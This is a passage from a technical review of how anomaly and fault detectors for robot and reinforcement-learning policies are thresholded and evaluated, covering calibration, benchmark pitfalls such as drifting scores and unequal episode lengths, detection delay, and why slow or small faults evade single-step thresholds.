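| Original SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Added runs for the threshold only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Added runs for training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Added runs for both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Measured by F1, using the added runs for training, which changes the score, helped more than using them to set the threshold. The area under a curve drawn through the nine settings gives the opposite order in three of the four tests. For π₀ on the real robot, every version did worse than raising an alarm in every run, partly because failures were common there and partly because the average includes very strict thresholds.

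Some of the test conditions, such as clutter and new objects, also occurred in the added runs. The results therefore don't show how much variety helps against an entirely new kind of shift, and Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that performance may still drop under conditions the added runs didn't cover.

### Using a normal-data threshold as a limit

A threshold from normal runs doesn't depend on which faults the developers happened to record. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compared such thresholds with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, using the same detector each time. Training pushes the detector's output towards 1 at some point in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones, so 0.5 is its natural boundary. The conformal thresholds came from successful runs of the training tasks. The table shows balanced accuracy:

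| Threshold | OpenVLA, training tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π₀, training tasks | π₀, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Conformal, constant | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Conformal, changing over time | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

On new tasks, the fixed cut-off lost 7 points with OpenVLA and 12 with π₀, while the conformal thresholds lost at most 3. These are averages of only three repetitions, which sometimes differed by 10 points or more, so the exact losses are uncertain.

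Developers with both kinds of data can combine the two thresholds. Using the normal-data threshold as a floor limits false alarms, because the classifier can then raise the cut-off but not lower it. In the Gaussian example, a floor at the 95th percentile would raise a fitted cut-off of 1 to 1.64. This would reduce the false-alarm rate from 15.9 to 5 percent, but it would also reduce detection of the weaker shift from 31 to 13 percent.

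Using the same value as a ceiling instead would lower a fitted cut-off of 2.10 to 1.64. Detection of the weaker shift would rise from 5.5 to 13 percent, and the false-alarm rate from 1.8 to 5 percent. A ceiling also ensures that very high scores always raise an alarm, even if the classifier learned an upper cut-off from moderate faults. Neither version makes the score respond more strongly to a weak shift.

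### Labelling new runs from time to time

The τ-bench results suggest that a few labelled runs can be enough to correct a badly placed threshold, though they won't place it precisely. In the Gaussian example, a threshold halfway between the averages of seven normal and seven shifted scores has a standard error of 0.27. An error of that size changes the false-alarm rate from 15.9 percent to 10 or 23 percent, depending on its direction.

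A threshold can also be unreliable when it is fitted on only a few normal runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a study of failure detection for robot policies, used 20 successful runs and a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, so the highest score among those runs became the threshold. A single outlier could raise it so far that some detectors missed many failures.

The sample for labelling should include runs without an alarm, because people who check only the runs with alarms can find false alarms but not missed shifts.

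### When refitting hides the shift

Regularly refitting the threshold on recent unlabelled data is safe only if those data are really normal. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* warns against carelessly chosen calibration data for the same reason. If the calibration set includes a run in which the robot damages a box, the detector counts that behaviour as normal and may raise no alarm when it happens again.

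Repeated refitting can hide a large change. Suppose wear raises the average score by 0.1 standard deviations a week, and every week the developers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the previous week's scores. The alarm rate is about 6 percent every week, barely above the intended 5 percent. After 20 weeks the average has risen by 2 standard deviations, as much as in the original training shift. By then, the first week's threshold would trigger an alarm on 64 percent of steps.

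Leaving out the steps that raised an alarm doesn't solve this, because a slow drift raises few alarms and most of its steps stay in the data. It also removes the highest 5 percent of ordinary scores, so the next threshold, set at the 95th percentile of what remains, is too low. Even with no drift, the false-alarm rate would rise to 9.8 percent after one refit and 14.3 percent after two.

Ackerman and colleagues compare each new batch of data with the same baseline rather than with the previous batch. This keeps gradual drift from becoming part of the reference, so small changes can add up to a visible difference. Developers can keep the original normal runs as the baseline and refit the threshold only after a change they know about and accept, such as a new camera. Someone should check that the robot behaved properly in the new runs before they become calibration data.

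## Testing the detector without fooling oneself

Scores can drift within a single episode. On the lunar lander, for example, a detector's score may rise at touchdown even on a flawless flight, and a careless tester will count that rise as a detection.

### Scores that rise when nothing is wrong

The obvious test is to start a fault partway through an episode and compare the scores after it with the scores before it. But the faulty steps are then always the later ones. In this invented example, the fault starts at step 4 and adds only 1 to each score:

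| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Run with fault | 10 | 12 | 14 | 21 | 25 | 31 |

In the faulty run, every score from step 4 on is higher than every earlier score, so the AUROC is 1. The same comparison in the clean run also gives 1, although that run has no fault to detect.

A matched-time comparison takes the normal scores from the same steps of a clean run. Comparing faulty scores of 21, 25 and 31 with normal scores of 20, 24 and 30 gives an AUROC of 0.67. The fault raised every score, but the AUROC is below 1 because it compares all nine pairs, not just those from the same step. Drift can therefore make a real effect look smaller in this comparison, but it can't create one.

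Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench, their July 2026 test of eight detectors on nine lunar-lander faults, around comparing each faulty run with a clean twin, a run with the same random seed and no fault. This comparison mattered most for the Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar stretches of movement diverge. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when they compared steps within the faulty runs and 0.539 when they compared the faulty runs with their twins. PEDM, the ensemble dynamics model, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874 and ranked first in the twin comparison. Simple statistics of recent observations came second with 0.839, and kernel density third with 0.730.

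Mittag and colleagues also pretended that a fault had started a third of the way through the clean runs. A detector whose scores don't drift should get an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. The Lyapunov detector got 0.812, and five others, including PEDM, got between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density got 0.376 because its score tended to fall during a normal flight, so a before-and-after test would understate how well it detects faults.

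Subtracting the drift afterwards is a poor substitute for a clean twin. The benchmark also reports an adjusted AUROC, calculated by subtracting the clean-run value from the original AUROC and adding 0.5. If the clean-run value is 0.67, even a perfect detector scores only 0.83. Mittag and colleagues use the adjusted figure only as a diagnostic.

Earlier studies often compared steps within an episode. Nasvytis and colleagues did this in 2024 when they tested DEXTER, the detector based on features of recent states. They started each fault at a random time, but the problem remains because the faulty steps still come last. Related fields have the same problem. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many recordings of machines stop soon after a failure, so a program that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right.

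A clean twin has the same seed and time step as the faulty run, but it may be in a different state. Once an engine sticks, the two flights diverge, so the comparison includes all the later effects of the fault. Exact twins exist only in simulation, so on a real machine developers can instead compare a faulty run with a set of normal runs at the same step or at the same stage of the task.

### Episodes that differ in length or difficulty

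Failed robot episodes often last longer than successful ones, as they did in the tests of SAFE. In the recordings that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used to study robot monitors, all 262 failures ran to the 220-step limit. Even an episode's maximum score then tends to be higher for failures, because it is taken over more steps.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured this effect on 500 simulated episodes of a robot policy that follows written instructions. Successful episodes had a median of 13 replanning steps and failed ones 28, and the step count alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. Four detectors scored between 0.836 and 1.000 over whole episodes. Over the first five replanning steps, which every episode reached, they scored between 0.444 and 0.629, and none was distinguishable from chance. With only 14 failures, however,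 the test could have missed a modest effect.

With an extra mug in the scene, the policy failed in 51 of 500 runs. One of the four detectors measures how much the planned actions change when the instruction is reworded. Over the first five replanning steps, this detector now did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.600. The other three scored between 0.51 and 0.52.

A short prefix can test only early detection. To test later detection, Li and colleagues compared only episodes still running at a given replanning step, so all had lasted equally long. By about the twelfth step, two of the other detectors had reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. The remaining successful episodes were mostly slow ones, so these figures don't measure how well the detectors separate failures from typical successes.

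Differences between tasks can inflate a result in the same way. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language-model agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but exactly 0.50 within each task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score.

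In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' larger collections of runs, more than 99.93 percent of the pairs behind the overall AUROC compared different tasks or different models. Difficulty alone was enough for an AUROC of up to 0.945. When they compared attempts by one model at one task, monitors that watched the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Developers deciding whether to stop a particular run need the AUROC from this last comparison.

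### Ten policies and faults chosen in advance

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues extended the benchmark when they studied their own detector, ACTI. They compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments: the lunar lander, a two-link pendulum, three walking or running robots and a simplified version of Breakout. They trained ten policies in each environment.

They also fixed the fault strengths before running any detector. Otherwise, researchers could try several strengths and keep those that suit their method, perhaps without meaning to. For each fault in each environment, they measured how much the fault changed the recorded data or the executed actions, then chose five strengths that produced roughly 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the largest effect they could achieve.

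Of the 54 combinations, 39 passed this screening. The others failed for reasons such as numerical instability or an effect that shrank as the fault setting increased. Only four faults passed in all six environments: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden change in the range of readings, and stuck actuators. Mittag and colleagues had planned to require six such faults, but lowered the minimum to four after the screening, before running any detector. The main ranking therefore covers only these four faults, all abrupt, and leaves out some of the hardest ones, such as delayed observations.

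The study treats each trained policy as one observation. Twenty test flights contain thousands of steps, but if they all come from one policy, they share its flying style and the detectors fitted to it. If that policy lands very gently, touchdowns may look unusually easy to predict, and more flights by the same policy won't correct this.

On the lander, a detector that accumulates deviations from the normal average had a mean AUROC of 0.637 over the ten policies, with a 95 percent interval of 0.598 to 0.690. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 between policies, which suggests that results from a single policy can be misleading. OOD-RL-Bench used only one policy, so small differences in its ranking may not hold for another.

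Mittag and colleagues compared two detectors by calculating the difference in AUROC for each policy. If the detectors are equally good, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so flipping the signs at random shows how large an average difference to expect by chance. Ten policies allow 1,024 patterns of signs, but a single policy allows only two, however many steps it provides.

The table shows part of the ranking by matched-time AUROC, averaged over the six environments. The last column shows whether a detector's scores differed significantly between the early and late parts of clean runs. Such a difference would produce a false detection in a before-and-after test.

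| Detector | AUROC | "Detects" a fault in clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | Yes |
| PEDM | 0.917 | Yes |
| Prediction error of a single network | 0.911 | No |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | No |
| Statistics of recent observations | 0.898 | Yes |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | Yes |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | Yes |
| Lyapunov | 0.630 | Yes |

Eight of the fifteen detectors falsely detected a fault in clean runs, including ACTI, even though it corrects for the usual score at each time step. A before-and-after test would therefore have exaggerated their results. They can still be good detectors, since ACTI and PEDM led the other methods in the table in the comparison with clean twins. DEXTER passed the check, so drift may not have inflated its 2024 results, although most of those came from other environments.

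Mittag and colleagues then tested whether the matched-time results could be due to chance. They swapped the labels "clean" and "faulty" in blocks of 25 steps, which keeps neighbouring steps together, and recalculated the AUROC, repeating this 1,000 times. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with the true labels.

Better testing can also shrink an apparent improvement. In an early trial with one policy and comparisons within episodes, giving the detector access to the policy's actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. When the test used ten policies per environment and clean twins, the gain was 0.010.

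### One fault, three different measures

Even a sound comparison can rank the same results in different ways. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of four abrupt faults in OOD-RL-Bench:

| Fault | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Statistics of recent observations | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sudden change in range | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
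| Changed dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck engine | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |

For the first two faults, all three measures rank the detectors in the same order. For the last two, PEDM and kernel density have nearly the same AUROC, but PEDM has far fewer false alarms at 95 percent detection, and kernel density raises its alarm about 250 steps sooner.

AUROC averages over all pairs of faulty and normal steps, whereas FPR at 95% TPR depends on the lowest-scoring faulty steps. Detection delay ends as soon as one faulty step's score reaches the threshold actually in use. If a stuck engine leaves some states looking normal, FPR at 95% TPR can therefore be high even when the detector raises an alarm fairly soon.

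The ACTI study set nearly all its thresholds by the same rule, but differences in AUROC still did not match differences in delay. DEXTER and kernel density had AUROCs of 0.905 and 0.715 but almost equal delays of 46 and 47 steps. PEDM's AUROC was only 0.012 higher than DEXTER's, but its delay was 12.5 steps.

### How much of a short delay is chance

ACTI had the shortest average delay of the fifteen detectors, 11.1 steps, with thresholds that let 5 percent of normal steps raise an alarm. As with PEDM's delay, part of this may be chance. Random alarms on 5 percent of steps, unrelated to the fault, would give an average delay of 19 steps, counting an alarm at the first step as zero. If these alarms are independent, one comes within 11 steps of the start of the fault in 46 percent of runs.

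False alarms also shorten the measured delay of a detector that does work. Suppose the fault always triggers an alarm after D steps, unless a false alarm comes first. With an independent false-alarm rate p per step, the average measured delay is

> (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^D = (1 − p) · (1 − (1 − p)^D) / p

Each term is the probability that no false alarm has occurred by that step. For a fault that lasts 334 steps, as on the lander, this gives:

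| True response time | Measured delay at 5% false alarms per step | Measured delay at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 17 steps | 11.1 | 16.8 |
| 50 steps | 17.5 | 48.7 |
| Never responds | 19.0 | 284 |

At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a detector that needs 50 steps to respond looks almost the same as one that never responds. A measured delay of 11 steps could mean a true delay of 17. At a 0.1 percent rate, the measured delay is much closer to the true delay.

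Correlation between steps changes this calculation. When false alarms come in long bursts, the gaps between them are long too, so a fault is less likely to start just before one. If the alarm is on for 5 percent of normal steps and each burst lasts L steps on average, the gaps average 19·L steps. Assuming that bursts start and end at random, a detector that ignores the fault would give these results over 334 steps:

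| Average length of a false alarm | Alarm within 11 steps by chance | Average delay by chance |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 step (independent) | 46% | 19 steps |
| 5 steps | 15% | 88 steps |
| 20 steps | 8% | 211 steps |

ACTI averages its score over 20 steps, so its false alarms probably last longer than one step, and chance should explain less of its short delay than the independent case suggests. PEDM scores each step separately, so chance may explain more of its 12.5-step delay. The share of normal steps with an alarm isn't enough to determine how much chance contributes to either delay, because it is 5 percent in every row of the table.

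Another result suggests that ACTI's quick alarms are mostly real. At the middle fault strength, Mittag and colleagues measured an average delay of 6.2 steps with the 20-step average and 2.2 steps without it, both well below 19.

Drift also changes the delay expected by chance. Suppose 1 percent of normal steps raise an alarm in the first third of an episode and 7 percent in the rest. The overall rate is still 5 percent, but the higher rate applies to a fault that starts after the first third, so the average delay by chance falls from 19 to 13 steps.

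Testers can use the clean twins to check the detector directly, without assumptions about correlation or drift. They can start counting at the same step in each clean twin as in the faulty run, and record how long the detector takes to raise an alarm. If it raises alarms roughly as quickly in the twins as in the faulty runs, it isn't responding to the fault.

Nasvytis and colleagues found that two statistical detectors for changes in a data stream usually raised an alarm at one of the earliest steps of an episode, before the fault began. Measuring delay only from the start of the fault would hide these false alarms, so they need to be counted too.

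An average delay can also hide misses. Mittag and colleagues count each miss on the lander as 334 steps, so an average of 45 steps over 20 runs could mean that every alarm came after about 45 steps, or that 18 alarms came after 13 steps and two never came. Leaving out the misses would be worse, because a detector that caught only the easiest run would then seem very fast.

### What to report

A detector can do well on the usual measures and still not be worth using. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged robot monitors by conventional measures of detection and timing, and the monitors passed in 61 of 75 cases. When they counted stopping and restarting the robot against the monitors, no monitor in any of 15 cases did better than never intervening.

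A report on a detector should give enough detail for readers to work out what its alarms would cost them:

- The threshold rule, the number of calibration episodes, and whether developers used any faulty runs to choose the threshold or other settings.
- The false-alarm rate per episode on unused normal runs, with the length of the episodes. The rate per step is useful as well, especially over the part of the episode in which the test faults occur.
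- The detection rate per episode for each type and strength of fault, with the number of separately trained policies and the variation between them. The report should also list faults that the testers left out, and why.
- The share of faulty runs with an alarm within, say, 10, 50 and 100 steps of the start of the fault, and the share with no alarm at all. The same figures for the clean twins show how many of these alarms would have come anyway.
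- AUROC from a matched-time comparison, or from episodes of equal length on the same task if the detector predicts failure.

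## Why slow and small shifts slip under the threshold

Most of the faults in these tests began at full strength, but wear, dirt and sensor ageing usually develop slowly, and some faults never become large. A threshold on the score of a single step can miss such shifts for several reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another.

### Early drift looks like ordinary variation

Suppose a normal score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and successive steps are independent. A threshold of 3.72 then gives one false alarm in 10,000 normal steps. Now a fault starts to raise the mean by 0.01 standard deviations per step. The probability of an alarm at step t of the drift is

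> p_t = 1 − Φ(3.72 − 0.01·t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value lies below x. The probability that no alarm has occurred by step T is (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·…·(1 − p_T), which gives:

| Steps since the drift began | Rise in the mean | Chance of an alarm on that step | Chance of at least one alarm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.3% | 9% |
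| 150 | 1.50 | 1.3% | 37% |
| 165 | 1.65 | 1.9% | 51% |
| 200 | 2.00 | 4.3% | 83% |

The median first alarm comes after about 165 steps, when the mean has risen by about 1.6 standard deviations. If the mean had jumped by that much all at once, the median first alarm would have come after about 36 steps.

When the drift is twice as fast, the median time to an alarm is 95 steps, by which point the mean has risen by 1.9 standard deviations. When it is half as fast, the median is 280 steps and the rise is 1.4 standard deviations. A slower drift triggers the alarm at a smaller size because the detector has more chances to catch it, but the fault still goes unnoticed for much longer.

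Lowering the threshold helps less than it seems to. At a threshold of 1.64, 5 percent of normal steps raise an alarm, and the median first alarm with drift comes after 12 steps. Without any drift it would come after 14, so nearly all of these early alarms are false.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still raise no alarm for a long time. Suppose the drift reaches 2 standard deviations after 200 steps and stays there for another 134. The AUROC over all 334 steps is 0.81, but about half the runs have no alarm in the first 165.

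### Drift in simulated tasks

The lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues includes a gradual drift in which the factor that multiplies every change in the lander's state rises steadily for 200 steps and then stays constant. PEDM, the ensemble dynamics model, had the highest AUROC for detecting shifted steps, 0.869, but took an average of 326 of 334 possible steps to raise an alarm. The detector based on statistics of recent observations took 81 steps, with an AUROC of 0.799.

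PEDM and the recent-observation detector both did better when the change was sudden. PEDM's false-alarm rate per step at 95 percent detection was 17 percent for the sudden change and 49 percent for the gradual one. For the sudden change, the recent-observation detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and raised its alarm after 27 steps.

The detector's 81 steps to an alarm under drift may be partly due to chance. When the benchmark delayed the lander's observations, the same detector raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, even though its AUROC for that fault was only 0.533. It could barely distinguish the fault from normal flight, so most of those alarms were probably false.

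In their later study of ACTI, Mittag and colleagues tested the same kind of drift on the lander, a two-link pendulum and the simplified Breakout. The table shows AUROC for a sudden change in the dynamics and for a gradual one, averaged over ten policies and five strengths:

| Detector | Lander, sudden | Lander, gradual | Pendulum, sudden | Pendulum, gradual | Breakout, sudden | Breakout, gradual |
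|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.790 | 0.729 | 0.948 | 0.894 | 0.727 | 0.667 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.803 | 0.720 | 0.936 | 0.879 | 0.890 | 0.809 |
| DEXTER | 0.737 | 0.679 | 0.766 | 0.707 | 0.874 | 0.801 |
| Statistics of recent observations | 0.723 | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.917 | 0.847 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.835 | 0.769 |

The full version of ACTI scored 0.724 on the lander's drift and 0.808 on Breakout's. Every detector in the table did worse on drift than on a sudden change, usually by 0.05 to 0.08. The ranking of the detectors depends much more on the environment than on the type of change. PEDM was the best of the fifteen on the lander's drift, but on Breakout it did worse than even the Mahalanobis distance, which scores one state at a time. A developer could not have picked the right detector for Breakout from the lander's results.

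The study's main ranking excludes these drift results because strong versions of the fault made the simulations of the three walking and running robots numerically unstable. Gradual drift probably matters most for walking robots, because their joints wear out, but the evidence for them is the most limited. For these extra faults, the study reports only AUROC, not detection delays.

### Labels that start too early

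Mittag and colleagues label every step after the start of a drift as shifted, including the first few, when the lander flies almost normally. A detector that doesn't flag those steps gets a lower score. In the ramp example, the AUROC is 0.92 once the mean has risen by 2 standard deviations, but only 0.74 over the 200 steps it takes to rise that far.

The same labels do more harm when they train a threshold classifier. Suppose the classifier gives normal and shifted steps equal total weight. If its shifted examples all come from the end of the drift, where the mean is 2, the best cut-off is 1. If they come from the whole ramp, their density is

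> f₁(s) = ½ · (Φ(s) − Φ(s − 2))

and the best cut-off, where this equals the normal density, is 0.64. The false-alarm rate per step rises from 16 to 26 percent. If the recording stops after 100 steps, when the mean has reached only 1, the cut-off falls to 0.33 and the false-alarm rate reaches 37 percent. The classifier has learned from its labels that scores well within the normal range are signs of a fault.

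Slightly shifted steps make moderate scores more common in the shifted group, so they move the cut-off even with equal weights, unlike mislabelled steps that are exactly normal.

Without weights, the error can go the other way. If only 10 percent of the training steps are shifted and the classifier is trained to maximise accuracy, labelling the whole ramp raises the cut-off from 2.10 to 2.53. Detection of the fully developed drift then falls from 46 to 30 percent of steps. In both cases the classifier correctly fits the labels it was given.

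Developers who create the drift themselves know how strong it is at every step, so they can leave the earliest part out of the training data and report the detection rate separately for each strength. A single rate for the whole ramp is hard to interpret. At a cut-off of 1, for example, it is 50 percent, although the detection rate reaches 84 percent by the end of the ramp.

### A reference that follows the drift

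Some detectors compare each score with recent scores instead of with a fixed set of normal runs. This helps when the normal level changes for harmless reasons, but the reference adjusts to wear just as it does to harmless changes. Refitting a threshold every week hides wear in the same way, and a reference that updates at every step hides it faster.

Suppose the detector subtracts the average of the last 50 scores before applying the threshold of 3.72. Under the drift of 0.01 per step, this average lags behind the current mean by 25.5 steps, or about 0.26 standard deviations, so the drift has the same effect as a constant shift of that size. The detector raises an alarm on about 3 steps in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 10,000 without drift. The rate is still the same after 1,000 steps, when the mean has risen by 10 standard deviations. With a longer window, the average lags further behind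 and the drift increases the alarm rate more, but the lag eventually becomes constant for any fixed window length.

A fixed reference doesn't have this problem. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for slow changes between a robot's episodes. It keeps learning from recent episodes, but it compares each new one with examples held out from the original data. Learning from recent data makes it better at detecting a change and leaves the reference as it was.

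### Faults that the policy corrects

A good policy corrects errors, whatever their source, and this can keep a growing fault from showing up in the states that a detector sees. Haider and colleagues' CartPole policy did so even under severe disturbances.

The lander offers a simple illustration. Suppose a steady descent needs 60 percent of the main engine's full thrust on average, so the policy fires the engine on 60 percent of steps. As the engine wears out, the policy fires it more often:

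| Engine power | Share of steps on which the engine fires | Descent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | Normal |
| 80% | 75% | Normal |
| 70% | 86% | Normal |
| 60% | 100% | Normal |
| 50% | 100% | Too fast |

The engine loses 40 percent of its power before the average speed of the descent changes at all. A score based on positions and speeds would stay almost flat until then, and so would the success rate. A detector that uses actions can catch the fault earlier, because either each firing slows the craft less than it should or the engine fires unusually often.

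The example also shows why a gradual fault can cause sudden harm. At 60 percent power the policy has no reserve left, so any further wear makes the craft speed up. Luo and colleagues make the same point with a bolt that slowly loosens but still holds, until it falls out. Someone monitoring only whether the machine worked would see nothing wrong until then. Luo and colleagues add that well-built systems often compensate for errors in several components, which can hide the errors until together they exceed what the system can correct.

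They imitated such a process with a robot that floats on a smooth table and uses a camera to steer towards a docking target. After each episode they laid another white strip over the target to mimic paint chipping off from repeated dockings. Each strip made the target slightly worse, and in episode 30 the robot failed to reach it.

A slow drift doesn't guarantee a long warning. The warning time runs from the first detectable change until the policy can no longer compensate, which depends on the task. Alarms triggered by measured harm may leave almost no time to respond.

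### Faults that stay small

A fault can also begin at full strength and still be too weak for the threshold. Mittag and colleagues varied the strength of the lander's sudden change in dynamics and measured PEDM's results:

| Factor multiplying each change in the state | AUROC | False-alarm rate per step at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.30 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.60 | 0.826 | 40% |
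| 1.90 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.20 | 0.927 | 17% |

PEDM's headline result for this fault, 0.927, was measured on a lander that moves more than twice as far per step as it should. When the movements are 15 percent too large, the scores of normal and shifted steps overlap so much that no threshold would work well. Waiting doesn't help a single-step detector much, because the fault never grows, so each later step is as hard to recognise as the first.

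The choice of score matters more for weak faults than for strong ones. In the ACTI study's main comparison, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.923 at the weakest of five fault strengths, compared with 0.827 for PEDM, 0.809 for the prediction error of a single network and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the higher strengths, the gap between ACTI and the others shrank to about 0.01 or 0.02. One would expect this pattern because ACTI averages over 20 steps.

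PEDM has the same weakness in the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues. On CartPole, its AUROC was at least 0.90 for the severe faults but only 0.59 to 0.82 for the minor versions of those faults. Both sets of results come from simulated faults that researchers chose, and neither shows how large a fault must be to matter on a real machine.

### Normal readings at the wrong time

Delayed observations can be hard to detect however long the delay is. At step t, a lander with a delay of k steps records the old states x_{t−k} and x_{t−k+1} with the current action a_t. If the policy chose the same action k steps ago, the recorded transition actually happened and is normal. A detector that checks one transition at a time can therefore detect the delay only on steps where a_t differs from a_{t−k}.

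This limits how high its AUROC can be. Suppose a share r of the shifted steps shows any sign of the fault. If the detector scores those steps above every normal one and does no better than chance on the others, then

> AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

If the two actions differ on 40 percent of steps, for example, even a perfect one-step detector reaches only 0.70.

PEDM was the best detector of delay in the lander benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.697. This is close to the 0.70 in the example, though the benchmark doesn't report how often the actions differed. Catching 95 percent of the delayed steps would have caused false alarms on 85 percent of normal steps. With its own threshold, PEDM took 323 of 334 steps to raise an alarm.

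On Breakout, the ACTI study found PEDM close to chance, at 0.540. DEXTER+C, which accumulates evidence over an episode, did best with 0.720, and ACTI reached 0.680. The study left out the other four environments because a longer delay sometimes affected the data less than a shorter one. Repetitive movement may explain this. If a running robot's stride takes ten time steps, an observation from ten time steps ago looks much like the current one, while one from five time steps ago shows the opposite leg in front.

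Noise that persists over time is another fault in which each reading can look normal. In Nasvytis and colleagues' tests, the noise became related over time without becoming stronger. In one version, each value depends on the one before:

> Y_t = 0.95 · Y_{t−1} + ε_t

where ε_t is new random noise. In the other, each value depends on the one two steps earlier, so Y_{t−1} becomes Y_{t−2}.

A model that predicts one step ahead learns in training that the last noise value doesn't help predict the next. If an observation consists only of noise, the model therefore predicts the average every time. Its error depends on how large the next value is, and the distribution of those values hasn't changed, so the distribution of errors hasn't either. This explains why PEDM did no better than chance in the simplest test, which had no task.

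The two-step version is even harder to detect. Each noise value is related to the one two steps earlier, but successive values are independent, just as they were in training. A detector therefore has to look at three or more successive values to find the change, however good its model is.

When the noise affected the observations of actual tasks, the results largely fitted this reasoning. The table shows AUROC for medium noise, which is strong enough to cost a policy trained with it about a quarter of its reward:

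| Task | PEDM, one-step | PEDM, two-step | DEXTER, one-step | DEXTER, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Two-link pendulum | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Robot arm (Reacher) | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The difference is clearest on the robot arm, where PEDM detected the one-step noise well and the two-step noise not at all. DEXTER, which uses ten steps at a time, did better in all six cases but had difficulty detecting the arm's two-step noise.

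Weaker noise was harder for DEXTER to detect too. With noise that reduced the reward by about 1 percent, DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.85. When the noise disturbed the arm's movement instead of its readings, DEXTER scored between 0.51 and 0.70 and PEDM between 0.50 and 0.55. All these figures come from comparisons within an episode, so normal drift may have distorted them.

Persistent errors can do more damage than independent errors of the same size. If a position reading is too high on one step and too low on the next, the resulting small corrections largely cancel out, but a reading that stays too high for 50 steps pushes the policy steadily off course.

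### Faults that appear only with certain actions

PEDM never raised an alarm when the lander's dynamics changed only on steps when the main engine fired. It still had the best AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.636, but a threshold set for 95 percent detection would have raised false alarms on 88 percent of normal steps.

The formula for delayed observations applies here too, with r as the share of steps on which the engine fires. If the main engine fires on 27 percent of steps, a detector that detects every faulty firing and is at chance on all other steps gets an AUROC of 0.64. A low AUROC for such a fault may therefore come from counting steps as shifted even when the fault is inactive. PEDM's failure to raise any alarm is a separate problem, because a detector can raise an alarm on a single faulty firing. Its scores on the faulty firings were evidently below the highest score in its calibration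 data.

Mittag and colleagues changed this fault for the ACTI study so that it made movements smaller whenever the policy chose a particular action. The lander and one of the walking robots failed the screening because at least one policy chose that action on fewer than 20 percent or more than 80 percent of steps. Two other robots failed because the fault had too few distinct levels of effect, so only the pendulum and Breakout remained.

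On the pendulum, no detector scored above 0.645. On Breakout, ACTI scored 0.894 and PEDM 0.600. The version of ACTI that ignores actions did just as well, with 0.897, which is surprising because the fault depends on the action. Averaging over 20 steps may be part of the reason, since it carries evidence from a faulty step over to the normal-looking steps after it. But the same averaging did little on the pendulum, so it can't be the whole explanation.

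Developers can make such faults easier to find by scoring each action separately. If a detector compares main-engine firings only with earlier main-engine firings, steps that the fault doesn't affect don't dilute the evidence. The detector still can't find the fault until the policy uses the engine.

### When the inputs don't change at all

All the faults described so far leave some trace in the recorded states and actions. A shift can also change what the inputs mean without changing the inputs themselves. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) studied this with a classifier, which is easier to analyse than a policy because its outputs don't affect the next input.

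The classifier uses survey answers from people in the technology industry to predict whether they have sought treatment for a mental health condition. Lafrance and colleagues fitted a causal model to the survey and used it to generate artificial respondents. They then weakened one link in the model, the effect of "my condition interferes with my work" on seeking treatment, to half its strength over 20 steps. The simulated respondents gave the same answers as before, but fewer of those who reported interference sought treatment.

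The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. It dropped below the chosen safety limit of 0.70 when the link had weakened by about 35 percent. This estimate is rough, since the crossing fell between 21 and 44 percent in repeated simulations.

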